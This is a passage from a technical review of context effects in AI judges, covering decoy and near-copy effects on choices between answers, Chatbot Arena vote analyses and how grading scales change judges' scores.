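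### Do the effects survive outside tables of numbers?

Two papers cast doubt on how widely the attraction effect applies. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that it may be confined to stylised product descriptions that give a number for every attribute, such as a durability of 7.2 for a toaster oven. The effect typically did not appear when people tasted drinks or saw the quality of a hotel room in a photograph. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 product classes. Only 11 attempts produced a reliable effect, and chance alone would produce about five significant results at the 5 per cent level.

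Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same issue of the *Journal of Marketing Research* that the effect occurs only when people have no strong prior preference between the target and the competitor, notice that the target dominates the decoy, and neither strongly like nor strongly dislike the decoy. On this view, many of the failed experiments did not meet these conditions. The reply makes the effect easier to defend but also narrower, because real choices often don't meet them either.

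Later researchers have largely kept the distinction between numbers and direct experience. He and Sternthal (2023), in *Beyond Numbers*, describe the attraction effect as reliable with numerical attributes but not with perceptual ones. But numbers cannot be essential to the effect, because animals show it without numerals and people show a smaller one when judging the size of shapes, as Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) point out in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*.

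This dispute matters for AI judges because the answers they compare rarely come with a number for each quality. A judge has to work out from the text how accurate, clear and complete each answer is, so it may fail to notice that one dominates another. But if the decoy is a copy of an answer with one mistake added, their nearly identical wording could make the dominance easier to notice than it would be in a table of numbers. Evidence from people therefore gives no firm prediction either way.

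### How to run a decoy test on an AI judge

Suppose a decoy test starts with two answers to a user who asks how to get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt. Answer A gives the method in two correct sentences. Answer B gives five steps and explains each one.

1. Check that the judge has no strong preference between A and B, for example that it picks each in 30 to 70 per cent of calls. Use separate calls for this check and for the test itself. Otherwise, pairs that looked even by luck will seem to move when the test measures them again.
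2. Write the decoy by making B worse, for instance by replacing a useful explanation with an equally long but empty one. Simply deleting the explanation would make the decoy shorter than B, and a judge that values brevity could reasonably prefer it. The decoy should still be more detailed than A, so that A does not dominate it.
3. Show the judge B and the decoy alone. If it does not pick B nearly every time, it has not recognised the dominance, and the test says little about attraction.
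4. Choose an unrelated third answer as a control. The judge should pick it about as often as it picks the decoy.
5. Have the judge pick the best answer from A and B alone, from A, B and the decoy, and from A, B and the control. Use both possible orders of two answers and all six orders of three equally often, and repeat each several times.

Matching the strength of the control matters because some judges occasionally pick a slot regardless of which answer is in it. Suppose a judge prefers A to B at odds of 3 to 1 but picks a random slot in 10 per cent of calls. Its measured odds are 2.74 to 1 beside a third answer that it never prefers, but 2.54 to 1 beside one that it prefers half the time, even though its real preference between A and B is the same in both cases. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, warn that balancing the order of the answers does not remove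 this distortion, and recommend a control of matching strength. The distortion disappears if the judge likes A and B equally.

If A and B split the choices evenly when alone, the results with the decoy could look like this:

| Shares of A, B and decoy | Odds of B over A | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5%, 47.5%, 5% | 1.00 | met | met |
| 45%, 50%, 5% | 1.11 | violated | met |
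| 44%, 53%, 3% | 1.20 | violated | violated |

In the second row, the decoy's share comes entirely from A. In the third row, adding an answer worse than B raises B's share by three points. If the control raised B's share just as much, the cause would be the presence of any third answer rather than dominance.

A decoy made from A should move the choice the other way, which provides a further check. In Simonson's experiment, 31 per cent of students chose a $1.90 beer over a better one at $2.80. Adding a decoy dominated by the cheaper beer raised this to 43 per cent, and adding one dominated by the more expensive beer lowered it to 19 per cent.

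Small effects take many calls to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in B's share from 50 to 60 per cent, an evaluator needs about 385 calls with the decoy and 385 without. Detecting a rise from 50 to 53 per cent takes about 4,350 of each. A hundred prompts, each with 48 calls with the decoy and 48 without, would be enough if the effect were similar on every prompt. Each set of 48 calls can be split evenly across the possible orders of the answers, which number two without the decoy and six with it.

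Pooling calls from many prompts can produce a violation of independence even if the judge satisfies independence on every prompt. Pooling cannot create a violation of regularity in this way, because a decoy that does not raise B's share on any prompt cannot raise B's average share. A violation of regularity in pooled results is therefore stronger evidence than a violation of independence.

### Early experiments with products

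The first experiments had older language models act as shoppers. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (*Instructed to Bias*, 2023) asked models to choose between frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating. They used 432 prompts with two options and 5,184 that added a decoy, an inferior third option meant to favour one of the others, called the target. The prompts covered every order of the options. The bias score is the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it, calculated separately for decoys favouring the more expensive option and those favouring the cheaper one.

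| Model | Instruction-tuned | Score, dearer target | Score, cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | no | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-003 | yes | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| T5 | no | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | yes | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | no | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | yes | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 | yes | +0.38 | +0.05 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, introduces or amplifies human-like biases. The decoy results support this only weakly, because a score of zero does not mean the decoy had no effect. A model that chooses at random picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, which gives a score of −0.17. DaVinci scored close to that in both columns, and the researchers found that it almost always chose the last option. Part of the difference between DaVinci and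 its tuned successor may be that the successor's choices depended on what the options said.

Instruction-tuned models also tended to show a gain in only one column. If dominance were the only cause, both scores should be positive. GPT-4's scores suggest that a third option also pushed it towards the more expensive product. If the two effects add, the effect of dominance is the average of the two scores, about 0.21, and the push towards the more expensive product is half their difference, about 0.17. The same calculation gives a dominance effect of about 0.10 for Mistral 7B Instruct, 0.03 for DaVinci-003 and 0.01 for Flan-T5. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive option almost every time even without a decoy, so a decoy could not have raised that option's share much.

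### Choosing between job candidates

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo act as recruiters for six jobs. They described each candidate by two equally important qualifications. For a nursing job, the target had 3 years of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care, the competitor had 6 and 3, and the decoy had 2 and 5. The researchers presented the candidates in all six possible orders. They read GPT-3.5's choice probabilities directly and sampled 600 choices from GPT-4 Turbo for each comparison.

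The decoy raised the target's chances for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts, but the average effect was larger for GPT-4. In one order of the nursing candidates, GPT-4's probability of choosing the target rose from almost zero to almost one. The order of the candidates also strongly influenced the choice, with or without the decoy, so an experiment with only one order could have found almost any effect.

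Valkanova and Yordanov then tried the decoy at every combination of qualifications. The decoy usually helped the target when only the target dominated it, helped the competitor when only the competitor dominated it, and had little influence when both did. When both qualifications were years of experience, the effect was strongest if the decoy had fewer years than the target on each. When one qualification was a university degree, the effect was strongest if the decoy had the same degree as the target. With that decoy, GPT-4 showed a clear attraction effect even for mechanical engineer, the one job that had been an exception. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. Adding a third candidate with 1 and 8 years of experience made the target the middle option and raised its chances of being chosen.

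Warning GPT-4 about the decoy effect did not reliably reduce its bias, even though the long warning explained the effect, gave an example and advised comparing candidates in pairs. The warning reduced or reversed the bias for some jobs and slightly increased it for others. The test covered only six jobs, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

These models are out of date, but newer ones are not necessarily less sensitive to context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) examined how often models chose premium products when a cue emphasised either pleasure or function. Larger models were not consistently less affected by the cue, and reasoning before answering made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models more sensitive to it. The experiment used cues instead of decoys, so it is only indirect evidence about the attraction effect.

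### Swapping the third answer in UltraFeedback

In April 2025, Tripathi and colleagues tested whether a third answer affects a judge's choice between two others. The judges were two Llama 3 models, and the answers came from UltraFeedback. Each judge saw answers A and B with a third answer, C, and then with a different third answer, D. The researchers counted how often the preference between A and B reversed.

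| Judge | Third answer last | Third answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |

When the judges assessed only how well the answers followed instructions, the rates were slightly lower, at 6.0 to 14.6 per cent.

Random variation could account for all of these reversals. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability *p* whichever third answer it sees, and each verdict is an independent draw. Two verdicts then differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A judge that gave its usual preference about 96 per cent of the time on every pair would reverse 7.1 per cent of the time, and one that did so about 91 per cent of the time would reverse 17.0 per cent of the time. A judge with firm preferences on two thirds of pairs that chose at random on the rest would also have a reversal rate of about 17 per cent. All three judges would satisfy independence of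 irrelevant alternatives.

Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often the judge's preference reversed when it saw the same three answers twice. Without that baseline, we can't tell how many reversals the third answer caused. If repeating the same list produced reversals in 6 per cent of cases, changing the third answer would account for only about one percentage point of the 70-billion-parameter model's lower figure.

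The higher reversal rates with the third answer first are also inconclusive. The researchers kept A before B throughout so that changes in their order wouldn't affect the result, but putting the third answer first moved A out of the first slot. A judge that favours the first slot would pick A more consistently when A is there, so it would reverse less often even if it ignored the third answer.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, show how to remove the noise. They gave JEV every set of options twice and measured the log-odds between two of the options each time. To estimate the real change after adding an option, they took the squared change in log-odds and subtracted the amount that the differences between identical runs would predict. They found that a similar option took share from the one it resembled, which is the opposite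 of attraction.

This method needs adjustment for a judge at temperature zero, because identical calls return identical verdicts. An evaluator could instead reword the third answer without changing its meaning. If a reworded C reverses the preference between A and B almost as often as D does, the judge is reacting to small changes in the prompt, not to the quality of the third answer.

### What is known about free-text answers

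As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given an AI judge two free-text answers along with an inferior version of one of them. *Instructed to Bias* and the hiring study, which provide most of the evidence for attraction in language models, used products and job candidates with two attributes each. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also used products, to test whether models that imitate particular people reproduce those people's attraction and compromise effects. The UltraFeedback experiment used real answers, but its third answers were ordinary ones that could be better or worse than the first two.

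The closest recent experiment is by Bakshi and colleagues, who had four judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, choose among three answers to real user prompts. They used a control of matching strength and balanced the positions of the answers. But the added answer came from a model closely related to one of the others and could be just as good, so the experiment tested the effect of similarity rather than dominance.

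The question matters most when a judge picks the best of many answers from one model. Those answers can easily include a good one and a slightly worse version of it. If AI judges show an attraction effect, the worse version would help the better one beat a different kind of answer. A developer who could submit several answers might then add a worse version on purpose, as Valkanova and Yordanov warn that job applicants could send in a second, weaker CV. Showing the judge only two answers at a time prevents this, but it requires more calls to the judge and allows cycles in its preferences.

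## Does a near-copy of one answer change the odds between the others?

An AI judge that picks the best of several answers will often see near-copies, such as two drafts from the same model or answers from two versions of it. Unlike a decoy, a near-copy can be as good as the original. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds of choosing answer A over answer B to stay the same when a near-copy of B is added. Critics have argued since 1960 that those odds should change, so a judge that violates independence here may be behaving sensibly.

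### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection in a review of Luce's 1959 book, using the example of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. According to *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, by Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, L. J. Savage suggested another example, with a pony and two bicycles, and Daniel McFadden published the best-known one in 1974.

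In McFadden's example, a commuter drives half the time and takes a blue bus half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. A commuter who doesn't care about colour should still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. But Luce's axiom keeps the car and the blue bus at even odds. Since the two buses are equally attractive, each of the three options gets one third, as Bierlaire shows in *Nested logit models*, so the predicted share of driving falls from a half to a third.

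Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, works out the general case, where the odds of the car over the blue bus are *r* to 1. Under the axiom, adding a second bus lowers the car's share from *r*/(*r* + 1) to *r*/(*r* + 2). He adds that this drop could be reasonable if the second bus shortened the wait. The axiom fails when the new option only substitutes for an existing one.

The same problem could affect a contest between answers. Suppose a judge picks a short answer A and a detailed answer B equally often. If the judge obeyed the axiom, a developer who submitted B nine times, with a few words changed each time, would cut A's share of the wins from 50 to 10 per cent.

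### Three models that allow for similarity

In elimination by aspects, a model Tversky proposed in 1972, each option has a set of features, called aspects, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with heavier aspects more likely, and eliminates every option that lacks it. This continues until one option is left. Suppose A's aspects have a total weight of 1, and B and its copy share all their aspects, which also have a total weight of 1. Half the time, the first aspect belongs to A, and A wins. Otherwise A drops out, and because no aspect separates B from its copy, each wins half of the remaining cases.

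The nested logit, a model from transport economics, sorts the options into groups called nests. It picks a nest and then an option within it. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, describes how distinct the options in a nest are. If *s* is an option's score, the strength of a nest is

( sum of exp(s/λ) over the options in the nest )^λ

and the chance of picking the nest is proportional to its strength. When B and its copy have equal scores, their nest is 2^λ times as strong as B alone. At λ = 1 it is twice as strong, which is Luce's model. At λ = 0.5 it is only 1.41 times as strong, so A, which was level with B, wins 1/(1 + 1.41), or 41 per cent.

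Thurstone's model adds normally distributed noise to each option's score and picks the option with the highest total. If the noise is independent and equally large for each option, A wins a third of the time, as under Luce's axiom. But near-copies should have correlated noise. With a correlation of 0.75, A wins 42 per cent of the time.

| Model | A | B | Copy of B | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
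| Before the copy joins | 50% | 50% | | 1.00 |
| Luce's axiom | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Nested logit, λ = 0.5 | 41% | 29% | 29% | 1.41 |
| Thurstone, correlation 0.75 | 42% | 29% | 29% | 1.45 |
| Elimination by aspects | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 |

Every row satisfies regularity, since adding the copy doesn't make any existing option more likely to be chosen. Davis-Stober and colleagues note that elimination by aspects is a random utility model, so a shift of this kind isn't evidence against such models, though the attraction effect is. They also point out that the two effects can conflict. A slightly worse version of B is both a decoy that should increase B's share and a near-copy that should reduce it, so a test that adds such an answer measures only the net effect.

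### Why near-copies produce lopsided verdicts

Correlated noise also matters when a judge compares B with its near-copy directly. Let σ be the standard deviation of each option's noise and ρ the correlation between them. The difference between the two totals has a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ), so

p(i,j) = Φ( [ s(i) − s(j) ] / [ σ√(2(1 − ρ)) ] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. As ρ approaches 1, the shared noise cancels and even a small difference in scores decides the comparison. Compared with a pair whose noise is uncorrelated, the gap in scores counts for more by a factor of *k* = 1/√(1 − ρ). A gap that produces 55 per cent wins at ρ = 0 produces 60 per cent at ρ = 0.75 and 90 per cent at ρ = 0.99.

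McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, explains the intuition with a pony and two bicycles. A person's choice between the pony and a bicycle depends largely on whether they prefer animals or machines. That preference applies equally to both bicycles, so the choice between them depends on minor details.

The nested logit gives the same result. When the judge sees only two options from one nest, their log-odds equal the difference in their scores divided by λ, so *k* = 1/λ, which is 2 in both of the table's intermediate rows. Elimination by aspects gives a more extreme result. If the second bicycle differs from the first only in having a speedometer, with an aspect weight of 0.1, it always beats the first bicycle but beats the pony only 1.1/2.1, or 52 per cent, of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity therefore fails, as it can with correlated noise.

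### Human votes in Chatbot Arena

Bakshi and colleagues looked for these lopsided verdicts in 1.8 million votes that people cast on 129 models in Chatbot Arena between April 2023 and August 2024. Before using any votes, they used the models' public names and documentation to sort each pair into one of four groups: two versions of one model (such as GPT-4 from March and June 2023), two sizes from one generation (such as Llama 3 8B and 70B), two other models from one lab, or two unrelated models.

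They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a multiplier for each relation:

log [ p(i,j) / p(j,i) ] = k × [ s(i) − s(j) ]

Unrelated pairs have *k* = 1. The labels are needed because a separate multiplier for every pair would be impossible to distinguish from the scores. The main analysis dropped ties and used 1.14 million votes on pairs with at least 50 votes each.

| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier | 95% interval | Slope through shared opponents | Multiplier in 2025 votes |
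|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Sizes | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 1 (fixed) | | 0.99 | 1 (fixed) |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55 per cent to 57 per cent, and one of 70 per cent to 76 per cent. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the 8B version in 64.7 per cent of 7,797 votes, but their results against the same other models predicted 60.3 per cent. If noise is uncorrelated between unrelated models, the three multipliers correspond to noise correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20 between related models under Thurstone's formula. Unrelated models probably share some noise, so the true correlations are probably higher.

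The slope through shared opponents checks the result without fitting any scores. If model A beats model C at odds of 3 to 1 and model B beats C at 2 to 1, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats B at 1.5 to 1. The researchers averaged such estimates over at least three shared opponents and compared them with the direct votes. The two should match, giving a slope of 1 on the log-odds scale. The slope was very close to 1 for unrelated pairs, but direct votes between versions were 28 per cent more lopsided on that scale than their other results implied.

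Launch timing does not explain the pattern. Chatbot Arena often pits a new model against its predecessor, but unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The multiplier for versions was still 1.36 when every model had a separate score for each week. Ties matter more than timing. People declared a tie in 44 per cent of votes between versions and 35 per cent between unrelated models, and the multiplier for versions fell to 1.21 when the researchers modelled all the ties instead of dropping them. So people seem to find near-copies either equal or clearly different.

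The 2025 figures come from 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. The three multipliers jointly differ from 1 (p = 0.004), but there were too few votes to estimate any one of them precisely.

Similar wording may account for much of the effect. In the 2025 votes, an increase of one standard deviation in the similarity of two models' wording raised the multiplier by 12 per cent. Once wording was taken into account, the relation labels added almost nothing to the predictions, though they still improved them in a smaller set of 2024 votes. Similar meaning was a weaker predictor than similar wording in both sets. These results do not show whether one person's errors are correlated across similar answers or whether different people value different features that related models share.

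Votes on pairs of answers cannot show whether a near-copy draws choices mainly from the answer it resembles. PRISM, an earlier study in which 1,396 people rated up to four answers on one screen, offers some evidence. People's ratings of related answers were correlated, but a clear shift in choices appeared only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

### Does correcting the scores help?

On held-out votes, ordinary scores put the log-odds between related models about 9 per cent too close to even. Adding the multipliers reduced this error to about 4 per cent. The full correction, which uses six extra parameters in all, also predicts ties between related models. It improved predictions by 0.96 millinats per vote (a millinat is a thousandth of a nat, the natural-log unit of prediction error). Better predictions of ties accounted for 0.91 millinats of that improvement.

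The correction hardly changed the leaderboard. Scores moved by an average of 2.2 points on the site's Elo scale and by 8 at most, and no two versions or sizes of a model swapped places. About 89 per cent of the votes were between unrelated models, so the scores depended little on the votes that the correction affected.

The researchers also tested whether the correction carries over to new models. They learned the multipliers from the older votes, kept them fixed, and scored the 2025 models using only votes between unrelated models. They then predicted the votes between related models. The gain in predicting winners was 0.14 millinats per vote, with an interval from −2.92 to +1.68, so the test was inconclusive.

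The test had little chance of detecting a gain. Near even odds, the best possible gain is about (*k* − 1)²*g*²/8, where *g* is the gap in log-odds. With *k* = 1.1 and *g* = 0.5, close to the values for the new models, that is about 0.3 millinats, while the interval is 4.6 millinats wide. The frozen multipliers also seemed to overcorrect, making the predicted odds too lopsided. The researchers fixed the test's rules in advance, but they had already analysed the 2025 votes for other purposes.

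A lab that wants to know whether a new version beats the old one can avoid the problem by comparing the two directly. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates based on ordinary scores from votes against other opponents were off by at least 2.5 points, however many votes the lab collected.

### Four AI judges and a third answer

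Bakshi and colleagues used AI judges to test the effect of adding a near-copy to two other answers. Eight models answered 200 real prompts. The models included two pairs that differed in version (Llama 3.1 and 3.3 70B, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2) and two that differed in size (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen3 14B and 32B). The judges were DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano. Each judge replied with a single letter at temperature 1, and together they made 138,400 judgments.

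Let B be one model's answer, B′ the answer of a related model, and A the answer of an outsider. The judges chose from A, B and B′, and separately from A, B and an unrelated answer C of about the same strength as B′. The researchers rotated the answers through three orders and measured

δ = log-odds of A over B beside B′ − log-odds of A over B beside C

Independence requires δ to be zero. If B′ takes its share mainly from B, δ is positive.

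In the verdicts pooled over all prompts, δ averaged +0.10 (interval +0.05 to +0.16). It was positive for all four judges, ranging from +0.07 to +0.14. A shift of 0.10 would turn even odds into 52.5 to 47.5. That is far below the 0.69 that elimination by aspects predicts for an exact copy, but two versions of a model rarely give identical answers. In a nested logit with equally strong siblings, δ is (1 − λ) × log 2, so a λ between 0.8 and 0.9 would produce shifts of 0.07 to 0.14.

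When the researchers compared the odds within each prompt before combining them, the average shift was much smaller, at +0.03 (interval −0.03 to +0.09). GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 each still had a clear shift of +0.12. The estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (−0.04) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (−0.10) were not distinguishable from zero.

Pooling can produce the shift by itself, because related models tend to do well on the same prompts. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for poems, and the judge follows Luce's axiom exactly on every prompt. On code, A has a weight of 1, while B and B′ each have a weight of 4. On poems, A has a weight of 4, while B and B′ each have a weight of 1. The unrelated answer C has a weight of 2 on both kinds of prompt.

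| Third answer | Code: A, B | Poems: A, B | Average: A, B | Pooled odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (unrelated) | 14%, 57% | 57%, 14% | 36%, 36% | 1.00 |
| B′ (related) | 11%, 44% | 67%, 17% | 39%, 31% | 1.27 |

The odds of A over B are 1 to 4 on every code prompt and 4 to 1 on every poem, whichever third answer the judge sees. Yet δ for the pooled verdicts is log 1.27, or +0.24, because B′ takes a larger share of the verdicts than C on code, where most of B's wins occur, and a smaller share on poems, where most of A's wins occur. Matching C to B′ in overall strength does not prevent this, since each already beats the other half the time on average.

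In the judges' verdicts, related models tended to do well on the same prompts. Across prompts, the win shares of two versions of a model had a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models.

The pooled shift matters for a leaderboard built from choices among three answers, because the leaderboard combines results across prompts. Entering a second version of a model could lower the first version's standing relative to an unrelated model. A developer who uses a judge to pick the best answer to one prompt needs the within-prompt result, which varies from judge to judge.

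The AI judges also compared the answers in pairs. The fitted values of λ for two versions ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, equivalent to multipliers of 1.49 to 1.15, although the interval for DeepSeek V3.2 just included 1. This resembles the result from human votes, but the multipliers for sizes were above 1 for two judges and slightly below 1 for the other two. A single nested logit also did not describe both the pairs and the choices among three answers. For three of the four judges, the values of λ fitted to pairs predicted the choices among three answers worse than Luce's axiom did.

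### How added options affect JEV

Rajput and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, then made 299,463 calls to JEV to classify texts rather than judge answers. JEV had to match banking queries and other requests to short labels for what the user wanted, or news stories to topics. Each text had a correct label, so the results are only indirect evidence about choices between long answers.

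For each text, A was the correct label and B was the wrong label that JEV found most plausible. The researchers measured the log-odds between them with and without a third label, on 647 texts where both had at least a 5 per cent probability. To remove the noise between identical calls, they calculated

d² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2

where *d* is the change in log-odds after adding the label, and *n*₂ and *n*₃ are the differences between identical runs with two and three labels. If the noise in one run has variance *v*, the squared difference between two runs averages 2*v*, so half of it estimates *v*. Since *d* contains the noise of one run with each set, subtracting both estimates leaves the square of the real change, on average. With *d* = 0.4 and both *n*s at 0.2, the result is 0.12, a real change of about 0.35. The researchers averaged the squares over texts before taking the root.

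On the two main datasets, adding one label typically changed the odds between the other labels by 0.20 to 0.52 nats, depending on the label added. A change of 0.20 nats turns even odds into 55 to 45, and a change of 0.52 turns them into 63 to 37. Even an off-topic label that received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability changed the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats. On the banking queries, adding a label other than a paraphrase changed JEV's top choice in 5 to 6 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent when the researchers repeated an identical call.

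The direction of the changes only partly fits a similarity effect, in which a label takes share from the one it resembles. A label resembling the wrong answer moved the odds 0.10 nats towards the correct one, as expected. But a label resembling the correct answer did not measurably lower the correct answer's odds, and raised them by 0.10 nats when that label was listed first.

The clearest test added a paraphrase of the wrong label. It gives Luce's axiom and elimination by aspects sharply different predictions:

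| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6% | 34.4% | |
| Luce's axiom | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| JEV | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

JEV's correct label kept nearly all its probability, as elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase received only a third of the remainder instead of the predicted half. The researchers place JEV between the two models, but their predictions assume the paraphrase is exactly as attractive as the original, and JEV usually preferred the original wording. A nested logit that allows for this preference closely reproduces the averages when λ is about 0.2, which would make the paraphrase a close substitute for the original.

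The distortion grew with the length of the list. With unrelated labels as padding, the typical shift was 0.26 nats for four options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. A shift of one nat can move a probability of 0.70 down to 0.46 or up to 0.86. At 255 options, the padding received only 6.8 per cent of the probability, but accuracy over all texts fell from 85.3 to 81.4 per cent. When the padding used labels from the same subject until they ran out, the shift was smaller, at 0.80 nats, and accuracy was higher, at 83.9 per cent. Probabilities from lists of different lengths are therefore not comparable, and a threshold that works for one list may fail for another.

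Putting other questions in the same call had no such effect. Adding up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions changed the correct label's average probability by less than 0.0006. The researchers therefore tested a remedy in which they asked a separate yes/no question about each label. With this method, adding labels changed the odds by less than 0.02 nats. But choosing the label with the highest probability of a "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than having JEV choose from the list. The gap widened with 128 options, where the separate questions were 69.3 per cent accurate and choosing from the list was 84.9 per cent accurate.

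## Do a judge's numerical scores keep the same meaning?

Scoring answers one at a time rules out cycles and any influence from a decoy or a near-copy. But averaging the scores, or comparing them across judges, assumes that a 4 always means the same thing. One judge may be stricter than another, a judge may give most answers nearly the same high score, and scores may shift when an evaluator changes the scale or a provider updates the model.

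### Ordinal and interval scales

Only the order of the numbers has meaning on an ordinal scale, while on an interval scale equal gaps between numbers also represent equal differences in quality. Telling a judge to rate answers from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) sets the order of the scores, but it doesn't ensure that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

Averages depend on the size of the steps between grades. Suppose model X scores 5 and 1 on two prompts, and model Y scores 3 and 4. Y has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. Recoding every 5 as 8 keeps the grades in the same order but raises X's mean to 4.5, above Y's. If the scale is only ordinal, 8 is as good a label for the top grade as 5, so the means cannot show which model is better. An interval scale can be recoded only by adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number, and neither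 changes which mean is higher.

Some comparisons hold however the grades are renumbered, as long as their order stays the same. If one model's share of answers at or above each grade is at least as large as another's, its mean can't be lower. X and Y don't meet this condition, because all of Y's answers score at least 3, compared with half of X's, but only X has a 5. With two grades, such as pass and fail, there is only one share to compare, so renumbering them in the same order can't change which model has the higher mean.

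The difference between two grades and three also matters when the judge makes mistakes. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines when a judge's scores reveal the true order of the models without human labels. It assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes for every model and gives better answers the lowest score less often. Under these assumptions, a two-grade scale reveals the true order, but a scale with three or more grades may not, however many answers the judge scores.

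For example, suppose a judge gives half of model A's answers a 1 and the other half a 3. Model B gets 30 per cent 1s, 60 per cent 2s and 10 per cent 3s. If the judge makes no mistakes, A is better, with a mean of 2.0 against 1.8. But the same scores could come from a judge that wrongly gives a 1 to a third of the answers that deserve a 2. In that case, all of B's 1s should have been 2s, and B is better, with a true mean of 2.1. A's mean stays at 2.0, because A received no 2s and so had no answers that deserved one.

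### The effect of the scale

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales, then converted every score to a 0–100 range. After conversion, 14.2 per cent of scores differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7 per cent by more than 20. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average converted score was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale, 93.3 on 0–10, and 88.3 on a scale from 0.3 to 0.7. Scores changed more often on tasks that call for judgment (19.9 per cent) than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8 per cent).

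A scale's endpoints can matter more than its width. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, 16.0 per cent of scores differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points, compared with 81.5 per cent on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. This is probably because judges favour round numbers. If a judge gives its best answers a 7 on the second scale, that converts to only 80 points out of 100.

Some of the movement is probably noise. Two experiments used a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. On Arena-Hard, 28.8 per cent of scores moved by more than 10 points in one experiment and 13.8 per cent in the other. Scoring the same answers twice on the 0–5 scale would show how many scores move when the scale stays the same.

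The scale also affects how closely judges agree with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges and 12 graduate students score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which falls when one rater scores consistently higher than another. For example, if a judge always scored one point below the human, and the human scores had a standard deviation of one point, the ordinary correlation would be 1 but the intraclass correlation would be 0.67.

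| Scale | Reliability of human panel | Reliability of AI panel | AI–human agreement | AI–human agreement, MT-Bench | AI–human agreement, STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 0.517 | 0.905 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 0.570 | 0.878 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 0.470 | 0.928 |

Overall, agreement was best on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so this does not show that fewer grades are better. The students were also least reliable on the 0–10 scale, which may explain part of the low agreement there. The difference between 0–5 and 0–100 is small for 150 items, and the best scale differed between MT-Bench (open-ended questions) and STS-B (sentence similarity), although each contributed only 25 items.

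Li and colleagues also compared each judge's own scores across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation was 0.949 for rating toxic language but 0.740 for MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B's was only 0.479. Results from different scales are therefore hard to compare on open-ended tasks, even when the judge is the same.

### Severity and model updates

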